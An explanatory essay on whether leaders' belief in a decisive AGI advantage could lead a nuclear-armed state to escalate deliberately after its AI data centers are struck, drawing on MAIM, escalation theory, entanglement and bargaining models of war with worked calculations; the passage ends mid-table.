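# Belief in a decisive AGI advantage as a cause of deliberate escalation after strikes on AI infrastructure

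## Strikes on AI data centers and the kinds of escalation

Military planners have begun to treat the large data centers that train and run AI as possible targets. If one nuclear-armed state struck another's data centers, the victim could accept the loss, retaliate in kind or escalate further, in some cases toward nuclear war. It might escalate by mistake because it misread the attack, or deliberately because its leaders believed that whoever built the most advanced AI first would dominate everyone else permanently. Most of the relevant theory concerns escalation by mistake.

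### Advanced AI and where states build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs a broad range of important tasks at or above human level, though writers differ on where exactly the threshold lies. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who expect the second to follow quickly on the first usually point to AI research itself, which a capable enough AI could do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give an illustration. Take one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and run 10,000 copies of it. Even if all that labor speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of development fits into a year. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they wrote it.)

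The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Put less starkly, it is a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Bostrom asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would get that far ahead, and he thought the answer depended largely on how fast AI advanced from roughly human level to superintelligence. If the transition takes days, the leader probably finishes before the runner-up has started. If it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time and learn from one another. For anything in between, he thought either outcome was possible.

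A state with a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, is hard to dominate however far behind it falls in other respects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize those deterrents, perhaps by finding submerged missile submarines, tracking every mobile launcher, or shooting down any missiles fired in retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues present these capabilities as possibilities and don't estimate their probabilities.

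Work toward AGI depends on large data centers. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say a traditional data center needs twenty megawatts or more. They expect a single AI training run to soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Developers are planning even larger campuses, including an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas and one in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and power station. These sites are fixed and costly, and an attacker can stop work at one without touching the chips by hitting the power supply, cooling water or data lines. Iran struck commercial data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Chip plants are also potential targets, since few companies can make the most advanced processors and much of the production is in Taiwan. Most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which Vogt and Kollars think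 protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks, and bombing one would mean attacking the homeland of a nuclear power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states can already stop each other's AI projects, and that this could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

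Their reasoning starts from the position of the state that is behind. Suppose A is racing toward superintelligence and B is watching. If A loses control of its AI, B is in danger along with everyone else. If A keeps control, A may acquire a strategic monopoly, and B then survives at A's pleasure. Both outcomes are intolerable to B, so B disables the project before A can finish it. This is a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as distinct from a preemptive attack, which answers a blow thought to be imminent. B's options form a ladder:

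1. Espionage. B's intelligence services get into the developers' phones, office messages and facilities to learn what A is building.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders steal or corrupt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), spoil the training data, make chips fail more often, or tamper with chip plants. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which gives the saboteur cover.
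3. Overt cyberattack. B deletes code or knocks out chip cooling or a nearby power plant, and A can see that somebody did it.
4. Physical attack on data centers or on the power plants that serve them.
5. Wider hostilities, in which B attacks many data centers at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The fourth step is "likely unnecessary" in their view, and they want states to build up their cyberweapons so that it stays that way.

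The case for stability is that AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Above-ground data centers cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff could still threaten it once finished. A state that understands this expects to lose its project as soon as any rival finds the risk unacceptable, so it does not try to gain a decisive advantage. On this account, no treaty is necessary as long as every state recognizes the situation. The result might be a standoff that delays superintelligence until governments can agree on inspections.

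Critics dispute much of this. The proposal recommends that states make clear to one another how sabotage would escalate, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack and overreacts. It also recommends that they build data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and accept inspections, so that a nervous rival does not bomb a facility that only runs a consumer chatbot. Large stocks of chips would be kept away from rogue regimes. Most of these measures prevent errors or limit the damage. The proposal offers much less for the case where a state's project has just been wrecked and its leaders know who did it and why.

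### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The standard vocabulary for what such a state might do comes from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at the research organization RAND wrote for the US Air Force. The Air Force commissioned it after escalation in a war game got out of hand, surprising both the players and the people running the game. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More violence is therefore not always escalation, because the thresholds depend on how the participants see them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, alliance planners used cruise missiles against an air-defense target simply because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

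States often have no settled threshold for escalation. According to RAND, American leaders would not know how they would respond to the destruction of US satellites until it happened. The same is probably true of a missile strike on a training cluster.

Deliberate escalation means raising the level of a conflict on purpose, knowing that the opponent will see it that way. A government that had lost a data center to cruise missiles might fire on the attacker's data centers and on the air bases the missiles came from, knowing that this would begin a new stage of the war. It might do so to improve its military position, which RAND calls an instrumental motive, or to warn of worse to come, which RAND calls a suggestive one.

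Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee that the other will consider the action escalatory. An attacker might disable a power station to halt a training run, believing this to be limited sabotage, without knowing that the victim's leaders regard any attack on the national grid as the start of a general war.

Accidental escalation follows from an event that no national leader intended. For example, a missile aimed at an empty, half-built data center might go off course and hit an apartment block.

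A government trying to prevent escalation has to know which kind it faces. It can deter an opponent who is weighing whether to escalate by making threats or by showing convincingly that escalation would gain nothing. Neither works against inadvertent escalation, because the opponent does not know there is a choice to make. Explanation helps in that case. The two approaches can conflict, since reassurances meant to clear up a misunderstanding may lead a calculating opponent to think the government is reluctant to fight.

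Real crises also combine different kinds of escalation. In late 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and Washington failed to see that Beijing would find this intolerable. RAND classifies China's entry into the war as inadvertent escalation, which fits the American error, but the Chinese leadership deliberately sent its army across the border. Similarly, an attacker could consider a strike on a data center contained, and the victim could deliberately escalate in response.

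### Posen's argument and entanglement

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, described the best-known way a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side intending it. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, examined a war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet bloc. In RAND's summary, NATO would suppress Soviet air-defense radars and attack ballistic missile submarines in the Arctic Ocean. Together, these attacks would cripple Moscow's early warning and wear down the nuclear forces it counted on to survive a first strike. Soviet leaders who feared they would soon be helpless might then use nuclear weapons while they still could. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, developed the argument at book length and extended it to other states with both conventional and nuclear weapons. In his account, the pressure to escalate grows out of ordinary land, naval and air operations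 and does not depend on a mindless accident or on anyone's preference for nuclear war.

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge, 2017) makes a similar case about a conventional war between the United States and China. Chinese leaders could reasonably fear that American attacks were aimed at their ability to retaliate, and they might see limited use of nuclear weapons as the least bad response.

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has concentrated on entanglement, which here means that nuclear forces share facilities, networks or systems with other activities, so that an attack on one threatens the other. American early-warning satellites, for example, warn of a nuclear strike and also help defend against conventional missiles. In *For Better or For Worse*, Acton (2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes on such dual-use systems that are aimed only at the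 enemy's conventional operations but also weaken its nuclear command. He thinks the risk is growing because conventional and cyber weapons can now reach more of these systems, nuclear command relies more on dual-use assets, the United States has cut back on spares since the Cold War, and all three big nuclear powers are developing plans to attack enemy command networks.

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes three ways an incidental attack could cause escalation. The first is crisis instability: the victim fears for the survival of its nuclear forces and disperses them, issues nuclear threats or, in the extreme case, fires first. The second is misinterpreted warning. China might blind American satellites to get its conventional missiles past regional defenses, and Washington might wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack was on the way. The third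 is the damage-limitation window. Washington might judge correctly that no nuclear attack was coming but still have a reason to act at once, because it worried that the loss of its sensors and communications would soon leave it unable to find and destroy enemy missiles if the war later turned nuclear. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review threatened possible nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems, a threat Acton considers disproportionate.

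Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* (2021), reject the theory's "use it or lose it" logic and point out that states have often used dual-capable weapons in war without setting off a nuclear exchange. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it includes very few wars in which two nuclear powers fought each other directly, which are the wars Posen and Acton have in mind.

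### The question about AI infrastructure

This literature's arguments would apply to a strike on a data center if the data center also ran software for early warning or nuclear command, if its power plant also served a radar, or if the victim took the strike for the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. The overlap between AI and military systems may well increase. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves regard the careful integration of AI into military command and control as increasingly essential. But a remote campus that has its own power station and only trains models has little in common with an early-warning satellite. Whether the arguments apply will therefore differ from site to site, depending on details of wiring and workload that governments have good reason to keep secret.

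This form of the question assumes that escalation would be unintended. In Posen's and Acton's cases, the attacker is trying to win a conventional war and endangers the victim's nuclear forces as a by-product. The victim may misread what has happened, or may read it correctly and see its options closing. Either way, the attacker did not foresee the result, and the remedies are meant to prevent mistakes, such as by separating the systems and making leaders aware of how their actions might look to the other side. Neither man denies that states also escalate on purpose, but they were explaining a different danger. History gives some reason to consider deliberate escalation too. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. Neither Posen's argument nor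 Acton's explains why a government would escalate if it knew precisely what had hit it and its nuclear forces were untouched.

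## The claim that stakes alone could cause escalation

A government in that position could still have a motive to escalate, namely what the strike might cost it. The argument has four premises:

1. The victim's leaders believe that whoever reaches AGI first will gain lasting dominance.
2. They believe the strike could cost them the race.
3. They think escalation might avert that loss.
4. They value averting it above the added risk of war, including nuclear war.

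Most writing on AGI and war applies the belief in dominance to the attacker. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND asked when a state would use force over a rival's AGI program. Their main finding, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, is that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. The claim that stakes alone could cause escalation requires the same belief to motivate a state that has just lost a data center, and the finding about attackers doesn't automatically apply to that state.

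Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists four capabilities that AGI's advocates have attributed to it: military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against, defenses that could stop even a large nuclear attack, economic growth fast enough to transform the distribution of power, and propaganda tools that could reprogram a rival's politics. Mueller, a RAND researcher who also co-wrote *Dangerous Thresholds*, thinks that what leaders believe about these capabilities matters more for stability than whether they are right. Patell and Guest agree in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). They doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they expect that a government which believed one was coming might take extreme preventive action anyway.

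Leaders whose data centers are worth bombing may also be unusually likely to believe that AGI would give a decisive advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage as what drives an all-out race. But companies also build data centers to make money, so a big building program is weak evidence of what a president thinks.

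The second premise is doubtful unless a lead of a few months can decide the race, which is a rather extreme version of the first premise. Mueller points out that crippling the American AI industry would take far more than a few small strikes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by his RAND colleague Michael Mazarr, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller strike would only cause a delay, though some people think a short delay could decide the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves itself quickly.

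Which side was ahead also matters. In the MAIM proposal, the laggard strikes the leader. A leader that loses some data centers may only be brought level with its rival, an unwelcome result that falls short of subjection. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but that a state that already has AGI is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a state without AGI is to attack to prevent one. The victim would then be the laggard, facing a rival that already had AGI and had just wrecked its means of catching up. The four premises describe the laggard's fears in this case much better than the leader's in the first, although the laggard may also have the poorest prospects in any war that follows.

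The third premise requires only that escalation have some chance of success. The victim might hope to stop further strikes, or to set the attacker's program back as far as its own.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Patell and Guest say an adversary could see the risk of nuclear war as "a price worth paying" to escape a threat to its sovereignty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. It adds that either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (MIT Center for International Studies, 2024) takes the same crisis as evidence of restraint, since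 American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down one of their spy planes. Both readings are fair, but a government whose data center has been struck is deciding how to respond to an attack, as American leaders were after the plane was shot down, so on that decision the 1962 precedent favors Lin-Greenberg. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* argues more generally that because war is ruinous, states that do fight have strong incentives to keep the fighting contained, especially when it could go nuclear.

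In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the MAIM argument, which is close to this claim, into three steps and estimates a probability for each. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, there is about a 60 percent chance that it sabotages the American effort badly enough to delay it by six months or more. If it does, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its proponents describe.

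The last figure leaves a 40 percent chance that a sabotaged United States does not back down, but this includes outcomes other than escalation, such as continuing the work in hardened underground sites. Delaney's reasons for expecting Washington to back down bear directly on the fourth premise. He thinks the American public does not care much about a decisive advantage and would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. He concedes, though, that hawks might prevail by presenting a settlement as weakness. These are one person's estimates, but they show that someone can take the stakes seriously and still think the victim would probably give way.

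### Removing the other causes

An artificial case makes it easiest to see whether stakes alone could cause escalation. Suppose missiles destroy a desert campus overnight that has its own power station and does nothing but train AI models. Early-warning radars keep their power, submarines stay in contact with their headquarters, and the victim can still launch every nuclear weapon it could launch the day before. Entanglement between the campus and the victim's nuclear forces therefore couldn't explain any escalation that followed.

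Next, suppose the victim is certain who attacked it. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because US sensors would track the attack and very few countries could mount one. The source of a corrupted training run could be harder to identify. Finally, suppose the victim has intercepted the attacker's orders and knows that the attacker wants to stop the AGI project and has no plan to attack the victim's nuclear forces.

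Even if the victim reads the attacker's aims correctly, whether it still has a reason to escalate depends on what those aims are. If the attacker wants to stop AGI everywhere, and has perhaps shut down its own training runs, the truth is reassuring, because the victim has lost money and a lead but nobody is about to dominate it. If the attacker wants to reach AGI first, perfect intelligence makes matters worse, because the victim's leaders know exactly what they are about to lose and to whom. Delaney draws a similar distinction. He expects that China would probably trigger US escalation if it sabotaged US projects while racing ahead itself, and that an offer to constrain its own program would make the US more willing to negotiate.

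So a reason to escalate remains, at least against a rival that is still racing, and theory supports this. Patell and Guest separate conflicts that would disappear if both sides knew each other's motives and capabilities from conflicts that arise because a state would have an incentive to break its promises later. They cite 2006 work by the political scientist Robert Powell, which showed how a shift in power can turn bargaining into war even between states with complete information.

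The converse test would keep the missiles and the clear attribution but replace the AI campus with an equally expensive car factory. The victim would very probably still retaliate, because its leaders would want to punish the attacker, deter another strike and satisfy an angry public. The first round of retaliation is therefore weak evidence that beliefs about AGI caused it. The effect of those beliefs should appear afterward. A government avenging a car factory can stop once it has destroyed something comparable, but one that believes it is losing the AGI race would still believe that after taking revenge, so it has a reason to continue.

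The war in Ukraine offers a rough parallel. Foreign Affairs' *Playing With Fire in Ukraine* argues that Moscow and Washington had both become so committed to winning that each had powerful incentives to escalate rather than lose, and that Russia might use nuclear weapons if it faced imminent defeat. This argument does not depend on either side misreading the other. However, it was a forecast, and it concerned a war in which armies were already fighting.

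### Losing the deterrent and losing everything else

"Dominance" covers two different fears. Leaders might fear that AGI will one day give a rival what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, and leave their own state without a nuclear deterrent. Or they might expect to keep a working deterrent but still become subordinate to a rival whose economy is many times the size of theirs and whose propaganda shapes their politics. Mueller's list includes both, as does Delaney's definition of near-total disempowerment, which is met if the Chinese Communist Party falls or if China merely stops being a great power.

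Fear for the deterrent resembles Posen's use-it-or-lose-it problem, but the mechanism is different, so it is not a case of entanglement. In Posen's war, the fighting wears down the nuclear forces, whereas the strike in the desert case leaves them untouched and the threat comes from a technology that the attacker may have in a year or two. The victim's leaders have time to think, but they may conclude that their nuclear threats will never again be as effective as they are today.

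Fear of economic or political subjection is a much weaker motive for risking nuclear war. A state with a secure deterrent can refuse the worst demands later, so it has no deadline for acting. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can respond to coercion over important enough matters by raising the risk of nuclear war itself, however rich its rival becomes. Leaders who agreed with him might hate losing the race but still consider it far better than a nuclear war. The fourth premise is plausible mostly for leaders who fear losing the deterrent itself, or who think subjection would end their regime.

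### Stakes and entanglement together

Crossing the two causes gives four situations.

| | No entanglement | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | The victim retaliates as it would for any costly attack, and can stop | The victim fears for its nuclear forces or misreads a warning |
| **High stakes** | The victim escalates on purpose to avoid losing the race | Both motives operate, and each can strengthen the other |

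The closest real event is Iran's attack on Amazon data centers in the Gulf. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iranian drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Neither host country has nuclear weapons, and neither was about to lose a race to AGI because of the damage. The attack shows that states will strike data centers, but it can't show how a nuclear power would respond to losing its most advanced training site.

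When stakes are low but entanglement is present, the danger is the one Posen and Acton describe, and it could arise even if a government's leaders had never thought about AGI. The argument is about the reverse case, the desert campus, where stakes are high and entanglement is absent.

When belief in decisive stakes and ambiguous warning are both present, their effects may not simply add up. In an invented example, an early-warning satellite fails an hour after the strike on the campus. The failure is 90 percent likely if the attacker has begun a wider attack on the victim's nuclear forces, and 5 percent likely otherwise. Given the same ambiguous failure, a leader who had put the chance of a wider attack at 2 percent should raise it to about 27 percent, while one who had started at 20 percent should raise it to about 82 percent. Belief in decisive stakes would likely raise the starting estimate,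 because a leader who thinks AGI decides everything will suspect that the attacker thinks so too, and will wonder why it would stop at one campus.

The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* uses an analogy with forest fires, in which most sparks go out and background conditions often determine which ones catch. High stakes can also increase entanglement. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, which would put more AI, and perhaps more data centers, inside the nuclear system. After a real crisis of this kind, historians might never be able to tell whether the stakes or the entanglement had mattered more.

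### Whether an exaggerated belief is a misperception

One objection to calling this escalation without misperception is that AGI might not be decisive. If it isn't, leaders who risk nuclear war over it have made an enormous mistake, and the supposedly separate cause is misperception after all.

Leaders can misjudge what the attacker is doing, including who fired, at what, for what purpose and what comes next, or they can misjudge how much an AGI advantage is worth. Theories of inadvertent escalation concern the first error, along with the attacker's failure to foresee the reaction. A leader who understands the strike but escalates because they overrate AGI is still escalating deliberately.

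False beliefs have led to deliberate wars. *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) cites the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as a war to stop a rival from acquiring dangerous weapons. The weapons program that the US government suspected did not exist, but few people would call the invasion inadvertent.

Correcting the two errors also takes different evidence. A phone call and some satellite pictures might persuade a government that no second wave is coming, but they wouldn't persuade it that AGI is less important than it thinks. If anything, the strike suggests that AGI is even more important, because the attacker risked a war over the project.

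The distinction is not always clear. How close a rival is to AGI is a fact about the rival rather than the strike, but a government could still get it badly wrong. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a competitor's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Sarah Kreps, in her own chapter, locates the main danger in a long ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. If she is right, escalation caused by the stakes alone will be rare, and most leaders who escalate over AGI will be mistaken about several things. The objection is also right that if the belief in a decisive AGI advantage is false, correcting it would remove the motive. The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that a correct understanding of the attack would not be enough to prevent escalation.

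### Do wars begin by accident?

The historical record supports the view that leaders choose their wars. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century through the twentieth and found hardly any that could be called accidental. Pottinger and Turpin rely on him to argue that a collision or a missed phone call might give Beijing a pretext for war over Taiwan but would not cause one. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) notes that theories of deterrence, bargaining and spiraling hostility all still rely on the idea of accidental war, even though modern research suggests that the supposed prime example, the First World War, began through deliberate choices. Citing Blainey and Lin-Greenberg, Mueller assumes in his chapter on attacks against AGI projects that wars do not start by accident, so he concentrates on how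 leaders decide.

Other scholars give chance and error a bigger role. Lin-Greenberg summarizes several of their mechanisms: weapons or warning systems malfunction, military operations gain momentum that politicians cannot stop, or leaders mistake a limited action for a threat to their existence. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in the journal International Organization, presents a formal model in which conventional fighting can escalate inadvertently to a strategic nuclear exchange. In that model, the risk changes how much states should spend on conventional forces, even if the exchange never happens.

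The two camps are partly talking about different events. Blainey's evidence concerns how wars start, and he grants that "what is often unintended is the length and bloodiness of the war." Posen's argument is about a war that has already begun and turns nuclear, so a long list of deliberate declarations of war does not count against it. Past wars cannot settle the nuclear question, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

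Blainey's record only partly supports the stakes argument. It supports the view that leaders choose to fight, but he found that they usually do so because they expect a short and successful war, whereas the leaders in the four premises are frightened. Fear can be enough, since Mueller offers Japan in 1941 as a case where desperation led a state into a disastrous war. In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash say leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expect to end up at the mercy of deadly enemies and also believe that force can prevent this without a general war. The German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg used the same image in August 1914, and by Pottinger and Turpin's account he was confident that the dice would fall Germany's way. Despair about the AGI race would give the leaders of a struck nuclear power a reason to want a way out, but they would also need some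 confidence that escalation could provide it.

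## How belief in decisive advantage changes a leader's calculation

A government that has lost data centers and is sure AGI will give a decisive advantage could still try to negotiate with the attacker. The two could agree to share the benefits of AGI, cap the size of their data centers, or exchange compensation for a promise of no further strikes. A war between nuclear powers would destroy much of what they were fighting over, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting would. Anyone who thinks a well-informed leader might escalate anyway has to explain why the two sides could not reach that settlement.

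### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders might miss a deal that both would prefer to war. The first is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve and has an incentive to bluff, so either may misjudge what the other would accept. The second is the commitment problem. Both sides can see a good deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can stop it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to advanced AI and gives more weight to the commitment problem. If the victim of an attack understood it perfectly, only the commitment problem, of these two reasons, could explain a failure to reach a deal.

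A state that is strong today but expects a rival to overtake it may fight while its chances are still good. The rival would readily promise to treat it well afterward, since the promise requires nothing of it now and might prevent a war. But the declining state knows that once the rival is ahead, it can demand more and has every reason to. War can therefore break out even if neither side has lied or misread anything, and even if the declining state doesn't expect to be attacked later. In Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. This fits the fear of subjection through AGI quite well, because a dominant rival might get most of what it wanted without attacking anyone.

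The argument also conflicts with Blainey's view that states very rarely fight when they agree about their relative strength. In Fearon's model, the two sides agree completely about who is stronger now and who will be stronger soon, and they fight partly because of this agreement.

Fearon illustrates the problem with 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could destabilize Austria-Hungary from within. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep the promise. Fearon thinks this problem made Berlin much more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself, and he suspects that it usually operates in combination with other causes.

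### How large the shift in power has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a shift in power is big enough to cause war between states with complete information. In the model, two states divide a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory, period after period. Either can fight to win the whole stream, but war permanently destroys part of it. The rising state can try to buy off its rival by giving up everything in the first period and promising a share of what comes later. It cannot credibly promise to keep less for itself than it could win by fighting once it is stronger. War follows if the best credible offer is worth less to the declining state than fighting at once. For very patient states, which care almost as much about the future as about the present, this is certain to happen when

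Δ(1 − d) > d

Δ (delta) is how much the declining state's probability of winning a war falls if it waits, and d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys.

Suppose the declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 now and 0.2 later, so Δ is 0.4, and war destroys a fifth of the benefits. Fighting now gives it 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent of the original benefits. If it waits, the rival could get 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, by fighting, and will accept no less in a settlement. That leaves the declining state 36 percent, which is less than 48, so it fights now. If war destroyed two-fifths of the benefits, fighting now would give it 36 percent and waiting would give it 52 percent, so it would accept its decline.

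If war destroys half the benefits or more, no shift in power is large enough to meet the condition, because Δ cannot be greater than 1. That makes the theory hard to apply to nuclear powers, since an all-out nuclear war would surely destroy more than half of what either side values. Fearon's earlier version of the condition doesn't have this limit because it treats the damage from war as a fixed loss. That loss becomes trivial next to an endless future, so very patient leaders would fight over almost any decline. Powell's assumption that war destroys a share of the benefits seems closer to nuclear war.

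The theory can still apply if escalation brings only a risk of nuclear war. States in this model care only about average outcomes, so d can stand for an average loss. A confrontation with a 10 percent chance of destroying everything and a 90 percent chance of destroying nothing has an average d of 0.1, and a shift of just over 0.11 would be enough for war. At a 40 percent chance, the shift would have to exceed 0.67. Leaders who believe that AGI will be decisive expect an enormous shift, so they would run risks that leaders who see AGI as one more valuable industry would not, but a 50 percent risk should deter both.

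Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, doubt that bargaining models fit this kind of race, because the rewards may be so large, and the change in power so abrupt, that it makes little sense to picture the outcome as shares of a pie. Powell's general answer to such arguments is that even if only one side can have the prize, the two could draw lots for it, with each side's odds matching its chances of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't, because the loser would refuse to hand over the prize. Dominance through AGI may well be indivisible, but the obstacle to peace is still that neither side can trust the other to honor the result.

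Powell also describes a case in which better information brought war closer. Britain and France made concessions to Hitler during the 1930s partly because they did not know how much he wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly sure that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. A government whose AI infrastructure had been struck might react similarly if it learned for certain that the attacker meant to finish its own AGI program.

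### The attacker's promises after a strike

A strike can reverse the positions of the two states. If the lagging state attacks the leader for fear of its future power and then continues its own AI program, it may become the rising power. The victim would then be in decline, with its nuclear forces intact but its AI program in ruins. The attacker might promise to share AGI, or never to use it for coercion, but the victim would have no more reason for trusting that promise than the attacker had for trusting the victim before the strike. If the strike only brings the two states level, neither is clearly rising, and the case for fighting is weaker.

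Promises made before anyone reaches AGI are easier to enforce. The victim could threaten to hit the attacker's data centers if the attacker broke an agreement to stop training. The threat loses its value once the attacker has an AGI that can protect it from retaliation. A truce therefore has the best chance if both sides think AGI is still some distance away.

The speed of a power shift also matters. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so each concession weakens the state that makes it. As long as each concession shifts power only a little, the stronger state repeatedly takes as much territory as its rival will give up without fighting. War occurs only if power would shift suddenly, for example because the next piece of territory contains a mountain pass that controls the whole region. If war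 destroys a fixed share of the benefits, the shift must also be fairly large.

A leader who thinks that each new data center adds a little to a country's power could tolerate losing a few. A leader who believes that AI will start to improve itself rapidly once computing capacity passes some threshold may see the next data center as decisive. The two could agree on the facts of the strike and disagree only about what AGI does.

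A strong objection to using these models for AGI is that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make (Debs and Monteiro 2014, *Known Unknowns*). If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the government knows that going ahead would provoke a preventive war and so doesn't invest. If it can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Because the rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Monteiro) states that when shifts in power come from such investments, preventive war requires uncertainty about them.

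The first half of this argument resembles MAIM. A strike means that this kind of deterrence has already failed at least once, so the two sides were probably uncertain about something. The same result implies that, after the strike, the attacker ought to give up its own program if the victim can see everything it is doing and can credibly threaten to stop it. In practice, a satellite can photograph a data center but can't easily show what its chips are computing, so the victim might escalate because it can't rule out a secret training run.

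Stakes and imperfect information would therefore probably both contribute to a real decision to escalate. But companies are developing AI largely for commercial reasons, so part of the change in power would come from ordinary economic growth, which a government can't give up so easily to reassure a rival. The Debs and Monteiro result applies less strongly to that part of the change.

### An illustrative calculation

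The commitment problem explains why a leader might be unable to bargain away the danger. A simple calculation with invented numbers can show when averting it might seem worth risking nuclear war.

Set the cost of nuclear war at 100. L is the cost of subjection to the rival on the same scale, so a leader who sets L at 60 considers subjection a bit more than half as bad as nuclear war. The leader's probability that AGI will be decisive is p. If it is decisive, escalation improves the odds of avoiding subjection by g, which depends on what the victim can still achieve by force after the strike. Escalation also adds r to the probability of nuclear war. It pays when

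p × g × L > r × 100

With L at 60, g at 0.3 and r at 0.1, the left side is 18 times p and the right side is 10, so p has to exceed about 0.56. If escalation improves the odds by only 0.1 (g = 0.1), the left side is at most 6, so the condition fails even if the leader is certain that AGI would give a decisive advantage.

| L | g | r | Escalation pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
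| 60 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
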